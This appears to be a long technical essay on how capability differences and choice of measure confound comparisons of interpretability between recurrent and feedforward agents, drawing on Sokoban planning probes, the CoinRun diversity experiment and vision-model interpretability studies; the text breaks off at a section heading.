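# Capability differences and choice of measure as confounds when comparing the interpretability of agent architectures

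## What it means to say that one agent architecture is more interpretable

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds, where it holds it, and how that information shapes the output. Most of this work examines one network at a time, but some asks whether one architecture tends to produce networks that people can understand more easily than another does. An architecture is the structure a designer chooses before training, as distinct from the weights that training sets. Agents here are trained networks that choose actions step by step in an environment, and a typical claim about them is that recurrent Sokoban agents have more readable plans than feedforward ones.

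In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a recurrent agent keeps a memory from one move to the next, and a feedforward agent does not. The claim that one of these agents is more interpretable than the other is hard to check because it leaves out which tool was used to interpret them, how well each agent played at the time, and what caused the difference. Two researchers could both accept the claim and mean different things by it.

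### The puzzle and the agents

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, or push it when a wall or another box is on its far side. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one careless early push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes apparent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A network that plays it well has probably worked something out in advance. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A plan is readable when someone can extract it from the agent's activations,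 the numbers the network computes as it runs, before the agent carries it out.

The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8-by-8 area for play. The collection has three difficulty sets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium set has 450,000 for training and 50,000 for validation, and the hard set has 3,332 levels.

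The same group designed the recurrent agents. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM layer keeps a grid of numbers that lines up with the board, and it updates the numbers at each square from those at neighbouring squares. DRC(D,N) stacks D such layers and runs the whole stack N times for every move:

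s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with f applied N times.

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the current board, f is one pass through the stack, and s_t is the state when the passes end. Because s_{t−1} is the state left over from the previous move, anything the agent had computed by then is available when the current move begins.

A feedforward network keeps no state between moves, so its output depends only on the current board. The feedforward agent in these comparisons is a ResNet, a stack of convolutional blocks with skip connections that add earlier activations to later ones. It recomputes everything at each move and can use earlier computation only through its effects on the board. This also matters for experiments that hold an agent on the opening position for a few extra steps before it has to act, called thinking steps. A DRC's state keeps changing during these steps,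 while a ResNet repeats the same activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the versions that most of the later comparisons rest on:

| Agent | Parameters | Computation for each move | Memory between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 1,285,125 (1.29M) | 3 layers, 3 passes | yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 987,525 (0.99M) | 1 layer, 1 pass | yes |
| ResNet | 3,068,421 (3.07M) | 9 blocks, 1 pass | no |

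All three learned from the unfiltered levels, for about two billion environment steps, with the same hyperparameters. The 2019 paper lists very different parameter counts, including more than 52 million for the ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues asked its authors, who confirmed that the sizes are comparable and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors.

DRC(3,3) and the ResNet differ in architecture, size and skill, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of memory. The DRC uses 3-by-3 filters and the ResNet 4-by-4. The DRC also feeds the encoded board into every layer and passes a pooled summary of the whole grid from one step to the next, which the ResNet does not do. The ResNet is more than twice as large, yet *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solves fewer levels. Recurrence alone does not explain the DRC's skill, since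 the agent played poorly when Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTM layers, which are recurrent but have no grid.

Agents that share an architecture name, such as DRC(3,3), can also differ in skill. Findings about "the DRC(3,3)" come from at least two networks. The one Bush and colleagues studied had trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as many as the one from Taufeeque and colleagues, and it received the board as a table of symbols instead of an image.

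The difficulty levels themselves depend on what particular architectures failed to solve. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues took a DRC(1,1), wiped its memory at every step, and kept only freshly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of easier levels and kept medium-type levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. Each set is therefore biased against agents that resemble the one used to filter it. A memoryless convolutional agent may look worse on medium levels than it would on equally difficult levels from a neutral source, and a DRC(3,3) may look worse on hard ones. The procedure alone does not show how large these biases are, but they make the percentage of medium levels solved a slightly biased measure for comparing a recurrent agent with a feedforward one.

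### The tools that do the reading

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In Sokoban, that quantity is usually the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, if it ever does. An accurate probe shows that a simple model can extract this information from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses it.

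An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information the probe decodes. The researcher edits the activations, for example to change the probe's output for one square from "up" to "left", and then checks whether the agent pushes the box left.

Ablation is a blunter edit in which the researcher removes the contribution of one part of the network, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average, and checks what stops working. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use ablation to test necessity, measured by how much of a behaviour disappears when the part is removed.

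A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues formally treat the network's computation as a directed graph and define a circuit as a subgraph of it. The nodes are components or features, and the edges carry information between them.

Explanation length is the size of the smallest explanation that reaches a stated accuracy. On this measure, an architecture is more interpretable if its explanations are shorter. The unit depends on the kind of explanation, and might be edges in a circuit, lines in a program that imitates the network, or steps in a proof about the network's behaviour.

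Different tools can make the same network look more or less interpretable. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the next action inside DRC(3,3) by reading individual channels, each a single grid of numbers within a layer, and by training a linear probe over all the channels. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. On F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the probe did about as well as the best single channels, while the autoencoder's features scored 5.9 points lower than the channels on average. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyzes channels in much more depth, and describes many channels of a DRC(3,3) as direct records of the agent's tendency to move in a given direction. Someone who had tried only the sparse autoencoder would have concluded that this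 network is somewhat harder to interpret than it is.

Barez and colleagues distinguish five dimensions for evaluating an explanation: whether it attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it holds when the random seed or settings change, whether the components it names are causally responsible, and whether people can understand and use it. They hold that no single dimension suffices. Two architectures may rank differently on different dimensions, so calling one "more interpretable" is incomplete without naming the measure.

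### A causal diagram

It helps to write down what might influence what. Let A stand for architecture and C for capability, which for puzzle agents means solve rate, the share of a stated set of levels that the agent completes. Let R stand for representation, the way the agent's activations encode information, and M for the score that some interpretability measure returns. The arrows are:

A → C, A → R, C → R, R → M, A → M.

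The arrow A → C means that architecture affects skill, as in the gap between DRC(3,3) and the ResNet after equal training. A → R means that architecture affects how a network stores information, regardless of its skill. Taufeeque and colleagues could read plans from all three agents, but the DRC agents' plans improve over successive steps, while the ResNet's plan forms layer by layer within a single step and does not improve with further steps. C → R means that skill itself may change representations, so a better player could have tidier or messier plans because it is better. Researchers hope to measure R → M.

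A → M means that architecture can change the score even when the networks represent things equally clearly, because a tool may suit one kind of wiring. Barez and colleagues note that current methods have been developed and tested mostly on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and that recurrent designs raise new questions for these methods. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues make a related point about agents that run on language models: the usual circuit-finding methods assume that the responsible computation sits in a few components within one time step. By the same reasoning, a single-step method should suit a ResNet, which does all its computation within one step, better than a DRC, which spreads its computation over several.

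The problem arises in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, where Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compare the transformer Pythia-70m with Mamba-130m, which compresses past text into a fixed-size recurrent state. Pythia already had a public sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. Mamba had no suitable one, so they trained their own with 12,288. They acknowledge the mismatch as a confound but doubt that it explains their results. In one result, a Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capitals in a foreign phrase, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. They suggest that the recurrent bottleneck forces Mamba to pack unrelated patterns together. That may be right, but a sparse autoencoder with well under half as many features is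 also more likely to lump patterns together, whatever network it describes, and one pair of features is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The same problem affects the comparison of the Sokoban agents, though to a lesser degree. The box-direction probe for DRC(3,3) took 192 numbers as input for each square, while the probe for the ResNet took 1,024 because the ResNet has more activations. Extra inputs can raise a linear probe's score, so this mismatch could partly explain a difference between the two agents' scores, or hide one.

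For some measures, the diagram needs another arrow, C → M. Bush and colleagues explain that a square can't be labelled with the direction of its next push until the episode is over, because the label depends on what the agent goes on to do. If two agents play differently, their probes are therefore tested on different labels.

### Two effects of architecture

A confounder is a difference between the compared networks, other than the one under study, that could produce the observed result. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. Capability can be either. Suppose someone compares a DRC(3,3) trained for 250 million steps with a ResNet trained for two billion. Part of any gap in capability then comes from the length of training, so capability is a confounder. Suppose instead that both agents had the same training and the DRC played better because memory helps with long puzzles. Capability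 is then a mediator, since better play is one of the architecture's effects.

This gives two quantities that a study might be after. The total effect of architecture is

E[M | do(A = recurrent)] − E[M | do(A = feedforward)],

where E is the average over training runs and do() marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of merely observing. Capability may fall wherever training takes it. The effect at fixed capability is

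E[M | do(A = recurrent, C = c)] − E[M | do(A = feedforward, C = c)],

which holds solve rate at some level c for both.

The total effect of architecture and its effect at fixed capability can have opposite signs. In a simple linear model without constants, let A be 1 for the recurrent agent and 0 for the feedforward one, let capability (here, solve rate) be C = gA, and let readability be M = aA + bC. The total effect is then a + bg, and the effect at fixed capability is a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recurrence adds 10 points of solve rate (g = 10), that each of those points adds half a point of readability (b = 0.5), and that recurrence directly lowers readability by 2 points (a = −2). The recurrent agent would be 3 points more readable than the feedforward one overall, but 2 points less readable than a feedforward agent with the same solve rate.

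Real agents may not behave so linearly. The effect at fixed capability may differ between a solve rate of 50 per cent and one of 90 per cent, so researchers who report it must state the value of c. They cannot set a solve rate directly, as they can a learning rate, so in practice they look for checkpoints, copies saved at different moments of training, whose solve rates match. Holding capability fixed also does not remove the arrow A → M from the term a, which will still include any effect of a tool that suits one architecture better.

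The right quantity to measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team that will choose an architecture, train it as far as it can, and inspect the result needs the total effect. If better play brings clearer plans, that is a benefit of choosing that architecture, and a comparison that subtracted it would mislead the team. A scientist who wants to know whether memory between moves makes plans legible needs the effect at fixed capability. So does an engineer who needs either candidate to meet a performance target and gains nothing from exceeding it, because the agents that go into use will not differ in skill. Comparing two agents trained in the standard way measures something close to the total effect, but it is easy to misreport the result as a finding about recurrence itself.

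## Whether stronger agents have cleaner representations

A difference in skill between two agents distorts a comparison of their interpretability only if skill affects the interpretability score. In the causal diagram, skill can affect the score by changing how an agent represents the game (C → R), or directly, without changing the representation (C → M). Both would raise the stronger agent's score, but only C → R would make the agent easier to understand.

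### Better features and steadier play

The argument for C → R starts from generalization. An agent trained on a few levels can memorize them, for example by learning to jump whenever a certain patch of background appears. An agent that must handle levels it has never seen needs features that respond to what matters in every level, such as walls, boxes and enemies. People describe the game in the same terms, so they can recognize a feature that tracks boxes.

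This argument covers only things that affect reward. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, painted a random empty tile blue in each Sokoban level and tried to predict whether an agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game. Access to the agent's activations did not improve the prediction for a DRC or for a convolutional agent that they class as non-planning. They suggest that the agents may leave the blue tile out of their representations. General skill may therefore produce clear features for boxes but none for something else that a person wants to monitor.

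The argument for C → M concerns plan probes, whose labels come from the agent's own future moves. Suppose that an agent stores a complete plan, and that a linear probe reads it without error. At each step there is a chance e that the agent departs from the plan and never returns to it. The stored plan then gives the correct move n steps ahead with probability (1 − e)^n. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any real agent:

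| Chance of departing at each step | Correct 5 steps ahead | Correct 50 steps ahead | Completes a 30-step plan without departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 90% | 94% |

The two agents store their plans equally clearly, but the probe is much more accurate on the steadier one, especially at long range. The steadier agent would probably also solve more levels. Thirty steps is the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. If every departure were fatal, the last column would therefore be the solve rate on a typical level, and solve rate and probe accuracy would rise together without any change in how the agent encodes its plan. The table exaggerates this effect because real departures are often harmless, since an agent can take a detour and return.

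An agent that samples its moves from a probability distribution can depart from its plan by drawing an unlikely move. Researchers can prevent this by always taking the most probable move, as Chung and colleagues did, but that doesn't prevent the agent from changing its plan.

An experiment on DRC(3,3) gives an idea of how much plan changes affect probe scores. The agent sometimes paces in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for computation. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the box-direction probe when these cycles began and at the same time steps in other episodes. F1 was 51.1% at the start of cycles and 68.1% in the other episodes. The network and the probe were the same, so the 17-point difference reflects how settled the plan was. An agent whose plan is unsettled more of the time will have a lower average score, even if its current plan is just as easy for people to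 read.

This complicates the comparison between the two DRC agents. The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4% on DRC(3,3), tested on hard levels, and 72.3% on DRC(1,1), tested on medium levels. On DRC(1,1), the probe predicted near-future pushes well and distant ones less well. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent's plan representation is limited to the short term, which fits its poor results on levels that need long plans. But an agent that stored a long plan and often abandoned it would produce the same pattern, as the table shows, so F1 alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

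Failed levels may instead raise a weaker agent's average accuracy. Once DRC(3,3) has made a level unsolvable, it tends to move in cycles until time runs out. Few boxes move during these cycles, so "never pushed" is the correct label for most squares and is probably easy to predict. A weaker agent fails more often and produces more of these labels. Their effect on its average depends on how the researcher weights the labels. Scoring only the levels that both agents solve, and reporting accuracy separately for near and distant moves, would remove most of this problem.

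A baseline that doesn't use the agent's inner state also helps when comparing agents. Chung and colleagues first trained a predictor on the board and the current action alone, then gave it the agent's inner state as well. They counted a prediction as correct only if all of the next five moves were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches ahead with a learned model of the game, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor was given the most visited line of the search. The gains for the DRC and the non-planning agent were moderate. If two agents differ in how predictable they are without their inner states, the gain over this baseline is a fairer comparison than raw accuracy.

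Chung and colleagues point out that the gain might arise because the activations contain a plan, or merely because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Sokoban has no randomness, so if a memoryless agent always takes its most probable move, the current board determines everything it will do. A good enough predictor could then reach 100% without using the agent's activations. A high baseline also limits the possible gain. If the baseline is 95%, the activations can add at most five percentage points.

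### The CoinRun experiment

A 2020 study is the most direct test of whether better-generalizing agents have more readable features. It used CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent avoids enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. Researchers trained a feedforward convolutional network on the game for about two billion steps and examined one of its middle layers. They grouped the layer's activity into a few features, according to how much each raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. Some of these features tracked coins, buzzsaws or enemies.

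The agent used these features. Editing the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share lost to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%. The agent also had other ways of detecting saws, since the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them when the researchers made the saws invisible.

The readable features all belonged to roughly one level of abstraction. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorized colour patterns, and later ones held hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects. CoinRun randomizes where objects appear, but it has few visual patterns and few rules of motion. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if, and only if, training is diverse enough at that level. Without diversity, memorizing works just as well as learning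 a general feature. They meant the "if" loosely, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two training runs for each number. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each agent. They looked at whether a feature kept focusing on the same objects, and whether its effect on the predicted chance of success made sense. The table averages the two runs and, for interpretability, the two raters:

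| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Generalization and interpretability both rose overall, but at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 points, while the share of interpretable features did not rise. This is partly because one researcher judged 53% of the features of one 100-level agent interpretable, while the other judged 9% interpretable. Without the 53% rating, the early part of the interpretability curve would be low and either nearly flat or slightly rising. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, completion rose by little more than one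 point and the interpretable share by about 17.

The researchers called these results primarily illustrative. The raters did not see the number of training levels but could partly guess it, because an agent that has memorized its levels gives a smoother prediction of success over time. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. They described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

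The rating criteria are also a problem, because raters marked a feature down if it made irrelevant background objects affect the predicted chance of success. An agent that has memorized 100 levels may use the background to judge how far it is from the end, an explanation the researchers suggested for one such agent. A person can understand that, but the feature still counts as uninterpretable because it doesn't make sense as a general way to play the game. To some extent, then, the ratings measured generalization directly, which is another case of C → M.

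The experiment also can't show that skill causes readable features, because more varied training could produce both without either causing the other. DRC(3,3) and the ResNet trained on the same Sokoban levels, so if training diversity makes features readable, the CoinRun result gives little reason to expect the stronger agent to have cleaner features. There is more reason to expect a difference if skill itself makes features readable.

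The researchers did not compare architectures in this experiment, since every agent used the same network. They had designed that network by modifying a larger standard one to make it easier to interpret without a noticeable loss of performance. The change that seemed to matter most was cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. They had no ratings to support this informal observation, but it suggests that architecture can affect readability when skill is about the same.

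The diversity hypothesis still seems to lack a direct test in another game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent with a similarly reduced network in Heist, where the player collects coloured keys in a fixed order to reach a gem. The paper covers one environment and one architecture, and identifies replication elsewhere as the most important next step. A direct test would vary the number of training levels in several games, with raters who cannot infer that number. It would also need to include a recurrent agent to support any conclusions about memory.

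### Evidence from vision models

Researchers have collected far more interpretability ratings for image classifiers than for agents, and most of these ratings give little support to the idea that stronger networks have cleaner representations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with a guessing task. Participants saw images that strongly activated one unit of a network (a single neuron or channel) and images that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

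The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, ranged from about 60% to about 85%. Participants did about equally well on all of them, scoring around 80% when the example images were natural photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, participants' scores appeared to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

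The 80% is less impressive than it looks because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, participants did much worse, so they had understood the units' strongest responses better than their ordinary ones.

The comparison between networks also has a flaw, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found by repeating the task with two of the nine. The repeat replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), apparently because they could use the images that did not activate the unit to get the answer by elimination. The original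 scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. With the repeat scores as baselines, the ResNet gained 23 points and the transformer 27, which reverses their ranking. The flat result across the nine networks could therefore conceal real differences.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the same task. A model of image similarity takes the place of the participant. For each new image q, it computes

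Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

where s is the average similarity to a set of images, E⁺ is the set that activates the unit most and E⁻ the set that activates it least. The estimated chance of a correct choice is σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where q⁺ is the new image with the stronger activation, q⁻ is the one with the weaker activation, α is a constant that sets the confidence, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The automated score closely matched the human ranking of the nine networks, with a correlation of 0.98. But because E⁻ is part of the formula, a unit can still score well by elimination, so the score probably has the same flaw as the human task.

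Across 835 vision models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. These models differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could explain the trend. The researchers also followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data, which kept the architecture and data fixed. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

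This trend is the opposite of the one in CoinRun, but the two experiments changed skill in different ways. The ResNet-50 became more accurate by training longer on the same images, whereas the CoinRun agents generalized better because they had seen more levels. Varied training may make features more readable, while long training may make them more complicated. If so, skill has no single effect on features, and anyone comparing agents of equal skill should also consider how each acquired it.

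Other measures and sets of models give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automated scores for how clear a network's concepts are and how many unrelated things each component responds to. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored as less interpretable, as did vision transformers. This is evidence that stronger convolutional networks have cleaner representations.

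Colin and colleagues replaced the guessing task. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and the models' performance on three vision tasks, and concluded that interpretability is independent of capability. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between performance at segmenting images and the plausibility of people's descriptions was −0.77 and still missed the usual threshold for significance. All six correlations for classification and segmentation were negative, so the data are stronger evidence against a strong positive relationship than against a negative one.

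Their participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest of the six models on the clicking task. The CoinRun ratings depended on researchers' judgment that a feature made sense, with no comparable test of whether they could predict its behaviour.

The vision results show that better performance does not have to bring more readable units in agents. They provide little evidence about plans, because an image classifier has no future moves to predict and none of these tasks tests whether people can follow a computation over several steps. Tools developed for image classifiers may not work on agents either. In the CoinRun study, the usual method for synthesizing images that activate a unit, which works well on ImageNet classifiers, produced only featureless clouds of colour for all but the first layer.

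### Equal behaviour from different internals

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, separate performance from representation more sharply than the vision studies do. They studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running a network on every pixel draws one picture. That picture shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the internal computation easy to inspect.

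One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into an ordinary layered one without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures looked identical.

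The networks were very different inside. The evolved one established the skull's left-right symmetry in an early layer and kept it, and some of its neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained one, symmetry appeared only at the output, after layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while in the trained network it distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

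They considered whether the trained network might look just as orderly if its features were read as combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. The disorder remained when they looked along other directions in the activations and when they changed weights in random directions. They displayed the weight changes that showed both networks at their best, and released all the others.

The two skull networks had the same layered architecture and the same behaviour on every input, but one was much easier to understand. The difference must have come from how each network acquired its weights. Similarly, even if two Sokoban agents solved exactly the same levels with exactly the same moves, their representations could differ for reasons unrelated to whether they have memory. Training each architecture several times would show how large such differences are when the training method stays the same.

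The experiment can't show how often this happens in agents. It covers a few pictures in what Kumar and colleagues call a toy domain, and human visitors selected every step of the evolved networks' development. Nobody trains Sokoban agents that way; DRC(3,3) and the ResNet both learned by gradient descent, so the skull networks probably differ much more than any two runs of the same agent do. Kumar and colleagues offer the work as a reason to doubt that good performance implies good representations, and one clear example is enough for that.

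### When skill distorts a comparison

Capability confounds a comparison of architectures when the agents differ in skill on the levels used for measurement, the measure responds to skill, and the question is about architecture at fixed skill. How much the Sokoban agents differ in skill depends heavily on the level set. At the end of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%, but on the medium validation levels they solved 76.6% and 59.4%. Skill therefore has much more room to affect a probe comparison on medium levels than one on unfiltered levels. A small gap on easy levels doesn't prove equal skill, though, since the CoinRun agents trained on 10,000 and 30,000 levels were almost equally successful and still received quite different ratings.

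The direction of the bias depends on the measure. Plan probes most likely favour the stronger agent, because its steadier play makes the labels easier to predict, although failed levels may offset some of this. Ratings like those in CoinRun favour the agent that generalizes better, at least when the agents trained on different amounts of data. For the guessing task on single units, the evidence leans towards a bias against the stronger network, but results from other measures are mixed, and all of this evidence comes from image classifiers.

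Knowing the likely direction of the bias from skill is useful even when nobody can measure its size. If a plan probe scores higher on DRC(3,3) than on the ResNet, skill could account for some or all of the difference. If it scores higher on the ResNet, the DRC's steadier play cannot be the reason, and the skill gap probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. Claims that a plan is present at all are even safer. Bush and colleagues found plan information even in a very simple ResNet agent, and if weaker play makes plans harder to read, they found it despite the bias.

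## What probe accuracy measures and how it can mislead a comparison

Two agents with equal skill and equally clear plans could still get different probe scores, because a score also depends on how researchers set up the probe. They choose how many activations the probe receives, which layers these come from, and which levels to test it on. The choice of levels affects how often each label occurs. The published scores for the recurrent and feedforward Sokoban agents come from setups that differ in several of these respects.

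### From activations to a score

To build a box-direction probe, researchers run the trained agent on a set of levels. At each step they record the activations at every square of the board, which form a vector g for that square. Once the episode is over, they label the square with the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it, or with "never". A linear probe has a list of weights, w_k, for each of the five labels k. It computes

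l_k = w_k · g

and predicts the label with the highest l_k. Fitting the probe means adjusting these weights until its predictions match the labels as well as possible, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on data that they did not use for fitting.

A probe with more inputs needs more weights. Bush and colleagues gave their probes 32 activations per square, so each probe has 160 weights. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) probe with 192 inputs and 960 weights, and a ResNet probe with 1,024 inputs and 5,120 weights. Extra weights let a probe combine information spread across more activations, but they also let it fit coincidences in the training data.

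Plain accuracy is a poor score for these probes because boxes never leave most squares. The precision and recall figures that Bush and colleagues published imply that about nine squares in ten carried the label "never". A probe that always answered "never" would be about 90% accurate without containing any information about the plan. F1 avoids this problem by scoring a label on the squares where it matters:

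F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the squares that correctly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but did not. Bush and colleagues compute F1 for each label and average the five results to get macro F1. The probe that always answers "never" gets a macro F1 of only about 0.19.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead pool the counts from different labels and compute a single F1. If they pooled all five labels, this F1 would equal plain accuracy, since every wrong answer would count once as a false positive and once as a false negative. But their score of 51.1% at the start of pacing cycles seems too low for accuracy, because a probe that always answered "never" would almost certainly score higher. They most likely pooled only the four directions. Either way, the two teams' F1 scores are on different scales and should not be ranked together.

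F1 still depends on how common the labels are. Suppose a probe finds 90% of the squares that a box will leave and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its F1 for detecting a push is 90% if boxes will leave 10% of the squares, but 86% if they will leave only 5%, even though its error rates on both kinds of square are the same. Levels with long solutions tend to have more squares that a box will leave, which raises F1, but they also have more distant pushes, which are harder to predict.

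### The Sokoban scores

Taufeeque and colleagues report these scores for the box-direction probe:

| Agent | Layers used | Inputs per square | Test levels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | all three | 192 | hard | 86.4% |
| ResNet | all nine blocks | 1,024 | medium | 84.5% |
| ResNet | best single layer | at most 128 | medium | 63.9% |
| DRC(1,1) | its only layer | 64 | medium | 72.3% |

The architectures determine the input widths. Each DRC layer has 64 numbers per square, 32 for each of the two parts of its memory. Each ResNet block has two sets of activations, which total 64 numbers per square in each of the first two blocks and 128 in each of the other seven.

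A researcher could use these scores to support almost any conclusion about memory and readability:

| Scores compared | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) 86.4%, ResNet with all blocks 84.5% | The two architectures are about equally readable |
| DRC(3,3) 86.4%, ResNet's best layer 63.9% | The recurrent agent is much more readable |
| DRC(1,1) 72.3%, ResNet with all blocks 84.5% | The feedforward agent is much more readable |
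| DRC(1,1) 72.3%, ResNet's best layer 63.9% | The recurrent agent is somewhat more readable |

The most natural comparison is between DRC(3,3) and the whole ResNet, since both probes cover every layer. But the ResNet's probe has more than five times as many inputs and is tested on easier levels. The DRC's probe also has an advantage, because Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode, when the DRC's plan is still forming. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so we can't tell from the 1.9-point gap which agent has the more readable plan.

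The width mismatch may matter less than it appears, because Taufeeque and colleagues fitted their probes with an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero. The ResNet probe may therefore use far fewer than 1,024 inputs, but they do not report how many weights remained. They suggest that combining the ResNet's layers produces a large gain because different layers compute different parts of the plan. That is plausible, but a probe with at least eight times as many inputs might gain something even if every layer contained the same plan with different errors.

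The score for DRC(1,1) is uncertain. The paper's text gives 72.3%, but a figure caption gives about 60%, compared with 84% for DRC(3,3). The figure shows F1 over thinking steps at the start of a level, when plans are still incomplete, so the lower number probably comes from a different set of moments. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because the same change of moments lowers the DRC(3,3) score by only about two points. Also, 72.3% is exactly the score the paper lists for another probe on DRC(3,3), which predicts the agent's own direction of movement. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the correct score is about 60%, DRC(1,1) falls slightly below the ResNet's best single layer, which reverses the last conclusion in the table above.

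DRC(3,3) and the ResNet have similar F1 scores, although the ResNet solves far fewer medium levels. The scores can be similar because the probe's labels record what the agent did, whether or not it worked. If the ResNet plans to push a box into a corner and then does so, a probe that predicts the push is counted as correct. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the two agents store long-term plans in similar ways but that the ResNet is worse at constructing correct ones. A single F1 score also hides differences in how well the probe predicts moves far in advance. Fifty steps before a box moves, the probe predicts at least 90% of moves correctly for DRC(3,3) and about 80% for the ResNet. Steadier play helps a probe most on distant moves, so this gap may partly reflect the DRC's greater skill.

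### Choosing a layer

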